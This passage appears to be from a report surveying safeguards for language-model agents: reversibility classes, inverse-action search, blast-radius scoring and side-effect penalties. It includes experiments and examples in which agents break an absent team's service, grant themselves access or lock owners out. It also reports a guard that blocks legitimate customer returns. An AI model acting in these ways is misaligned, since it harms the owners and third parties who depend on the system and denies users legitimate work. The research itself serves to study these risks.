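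Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five *reversibility classes*:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
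| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act without approval |

They classified 536 tools from 20 servers that connect language models to databases, web browsers, payment systems and other services. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless trusted information from its maker supports a lower class.

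The classes are judgements on which people can reasonably disagree. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of the tools with help from an AI system, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original class and 67 were stricter. The differences came partly from assumptions about who would carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change.

### Restoring a file and losing a colleague's work

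To qualify for R1, an action has to meet three conditions. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can already write that state back without help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery in cases where a colleague had kept working after the agent's edit. They used four versions of a text file and three ways of undoing the edit, and all four versions gave the same results:

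| Way of undoing the edit | No later work | Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague edits the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Works | Erases the colleague's edit | Erases the colleague's edit |
| Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Works | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Works | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone |

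Similar problems occurred in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project. The usual command for undoing a saved version steps back by one version. If a colleague had saved a version after the agent did, the command took the colleague's version off the project's main line and left the agent's in place.

In a database test, the agent created a table and a colleague later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the colleague's row. A penalty on the distance between the starting and final states would therefore be zero, even though the colleague had lost work.

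These tests suggest that an action can become harder to undo because other people build on its result, even without an event like a restart. A tool's class can therefore be correct when the agent acts but out of date an hour later.

The same action may be reversible on one computer and irreversible on another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

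The owner of a system can move a tool to R1 by saving the earlier state before each use. But saving one private file doesn't cover payments, other files, changes of access, or automatic processes that the edit sets off. Excluding changes of access makes sense, because if an agent opens a folder to everyone and later restores the old permissions, anyone who copied its contents in the meantime still has them. Waghmare and Sufi didn't test changes of access, so they place such changes in R3 based on this kind of argument rather than an experiment.

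### Searching for an inverse action

A fixed class for each tool can't reflect the state of the system at the moment of the call. *POLAR*, a program described by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, takes some of that state into account by searching for a way back before it lets an agent make a change. A person first writes down how each tool can be undone, using five types of relation:

| How the tool can be undone | Score |
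|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | $w$ |
| It can be reversed while some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | $w \times (1 - \text{loss})$ |
| It uses up something for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here $w$ is a number up to 1 for how confident the writer is in the entry. POLAR goes through the agent's proposed actions from last to first and looks for an undo step for each. If it finds a complete sequence $\pi$, the score is that of the weakest step:

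$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

It refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete way back. A way back with steps of 1, 0.99 and 0.81 scores 0.81, so the agent may proceed. Adding one irreversible step would lower the score to 0. Relative reachability instead takes an average.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 attempted runs for each pairing of model and business. POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 pairings. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shop tasks, the two models that had done best without POLAR each lost more than 0.2 points. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, though many customers probably had good reason to want them.

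These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. In a further test on the airline tasks, the researchers let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline system has none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. It still gained 0.087 points, about the same as the full version's 0.080 in that test. Much of the benefit may therefore come from refusing changes in general rather than from the search. The search does let a person inspect the proposed way back and see why POLAR refused an action.

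### Computing a blast radius

A different approach is to estimate how far the effects of an action could spread, which security researchers call its *blast radius*. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, describe a way to compute it from a *permission graph*. This is a diagram with a point for every user, program and resource, and an arrow wherever one of them has access to another. The blast radius of a user or program $u$ is the set of all resources that the arrows lead to:

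$$B(u) = \{\, r : \text{a chain of permissions leads from } u \text{ to } r \,\}$$

Suppose the owners' password in the eight-setting system opens their account, and the account opens the three files. Whoever holds the password has a blast radius of three files, although the password is only one setting. If the administrator right gives access to all seven other settings, its holder has a blast radius of seven. The four scratch settings give access to nothing, so flipping them has no blast radius.

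This ranks the tidy-up below the lockout without a forecast, because the graph already records what the password protects. However, simply counting resources has a weakness in common with the footprint view. A password for the four scratch settings would have a larger blast radius than the password for the three files.

Shi and colleagues partly make up for this by combining three scores for an action:

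$$R_P = \max(r_{\text{conf}},\ r_{\text{rev}},\ r_{\text{scope}})$$

The formula scores an access right by the largest of three values, which stand for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse and how far its effects could spread. An action can therefore count as risky for any one of these reasons. The formula leaves out how likely the harm is, so an access right can receive a high score before anyone has misused it.

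A permission graph also shows only who can reach what, so it probably would not have shown the link between Cloudflare's permissions change and the outage. Finding a link like that requires a graph of how the programs depend on one another, which is much harder to keep complete than a list of permissions.

### A side-effect penalty for cooperating agents

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested an explicit side-effect penalty on language-model agents. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase, with nobody available to review changes. Each could edit only the files it owned. Sometimes one agent needed a change in a file the other owned, and the owner could make it as a favour. Some of these changes were small, such as one configuration key or one access role.

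In some tasks, the obvious way to make the change broke a service belonging to an absent third team, though a safe way was always available. To decide whether a favour had caused harm, the researchers ran the absent team's tests, undid the favour if any failed, and ran them again. If the tests then passed, the favour had caused the failure. This is a practical way to compare the world with and without an action, and it does not depend on how much the favour changed.

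They tried three measures on GPT-6 Luna, with 200 of these risky tasks for each. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Measure | Favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 68 (43.9%) | 87 |
| Penalty for harming the absent team | 141 | 34 (24.1%) | 107 |
| After a failure, a list of the files edited | 165 | 42 (25.5%) | 123 |
| After a failure, the exact code responsible | 174 | 36 (20.7%) | 138 |

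The penalty halved the number of harmful favours but also made the agents somewhat less helpful. The agent in need of help completed 70.5 per cent of its tasks, down from 77.5 per cent. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked partly by reducing cooperation, and the total number of favours did fall. But the number of safe favours rose by 20, so the agents must also have chosen safe versions more often.

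Feedback about earlier damage reduced harm by a similar amount, while the agents gave more help than before. This is probably because the feedback described what had gone wrong, which an agent could use in the next task. But each row comes from only 20 runs of ten tasks with one model, so the difference between 34 and 36 harmful favours isn't meaningful.

The choice of model made a larger difference than any of these measures. In the main experiments, which had no penalty, between 0 and 1.4 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours on the risky tasks were harmful, compared with up to 75.2 per cent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

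A much stricter rule, under which the researchers told GPT-6 Luna to edit only what its own task required, also stopped the favours. But agents that needed a change from the other owner then had almost no way to finish their tasks.

Both the penalty and the feedback depend on tests that detect the harm. The researchers had written tests for the absent team, but a real team may have no test for the one setting that matters. Feedback is useful when agents do many similar tasks, but it arrives only after the damage is done, so it can't save files that disappear at the first restart.

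### Which of the four actions would these methods flag?

None of these studies tests relative reachability or AUP on edits to settings or passwords, so their results can't confirm the four test actions' scores under those measures. But applying the newer methods to the same actions shows what information each method would need. The table assumes that the agent saves the old settings before it acts.

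| Method | A. Registry edit | B. Tidy-up | C. Lockout | D. Self-granted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect labels | Only if the label reflects the restart | No | Only if the label treats a lockout as destructive | Only if the label treats new rights as destructive |
| Reversibility classes | If the entry mentions the restart, or nobody has classified the tool | No | Yes | Yes |
| POLAR | Only if an entry links the switch to the loss of the files | No | No, unless an entry marks it as irreversible | No, unless an entry marks it as irreversible |
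| Blast radius | Only if the graph links the switch to the files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Undoing the action and repeating the owners' tests | No | No | Yes | No |

The registry edit is the hardest of the four for these methods. POLAR would find an obvious inverse, which is to set the switch back. Even an entry marking the edit as reversible only until the restart wouldn't help, because the restart hasn't happened yet when the agent makes the edit. The reversibility classes have a suitable rule, since a saved copy of the switch doesn't cover files that an automatic process deletes. But whoever classifies the tool has to know about that process.

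The owners' tests also miss the edit. Every test passes before the restart. Some fail afterwards, but setting the switch back doesn't restore the files, so the tests keep failing and the method doesn't identify the edit as the cause. To find the cause, a tester would have to start from a saved copy of the whole machine and run it through the restart without the edit.

The lockout is easier, because people already know that passwords control access. It belongs in R3 even if the agent could reverse it, and the permission graph shows which files the password protects. A test of whether the owners can log in would fail during the lockout and pass once the old password was restored. POLAR would allow the lockout because the agent can restore the password, and relative reachability gives it no penalty for the same reason.

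When an agent grants itself access, it causes no failure that a test could find. The reversibility classes and the blast radius still flag the change, because they depend on what kind of thing the agent changed or what it could now reach.

The drawback of flagging actions by their kind is that agents doing legitimate work would often have to ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks. The agent would have had to ask 1,904 times, almost the same as the 1,895 times under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Of the 770 runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval.
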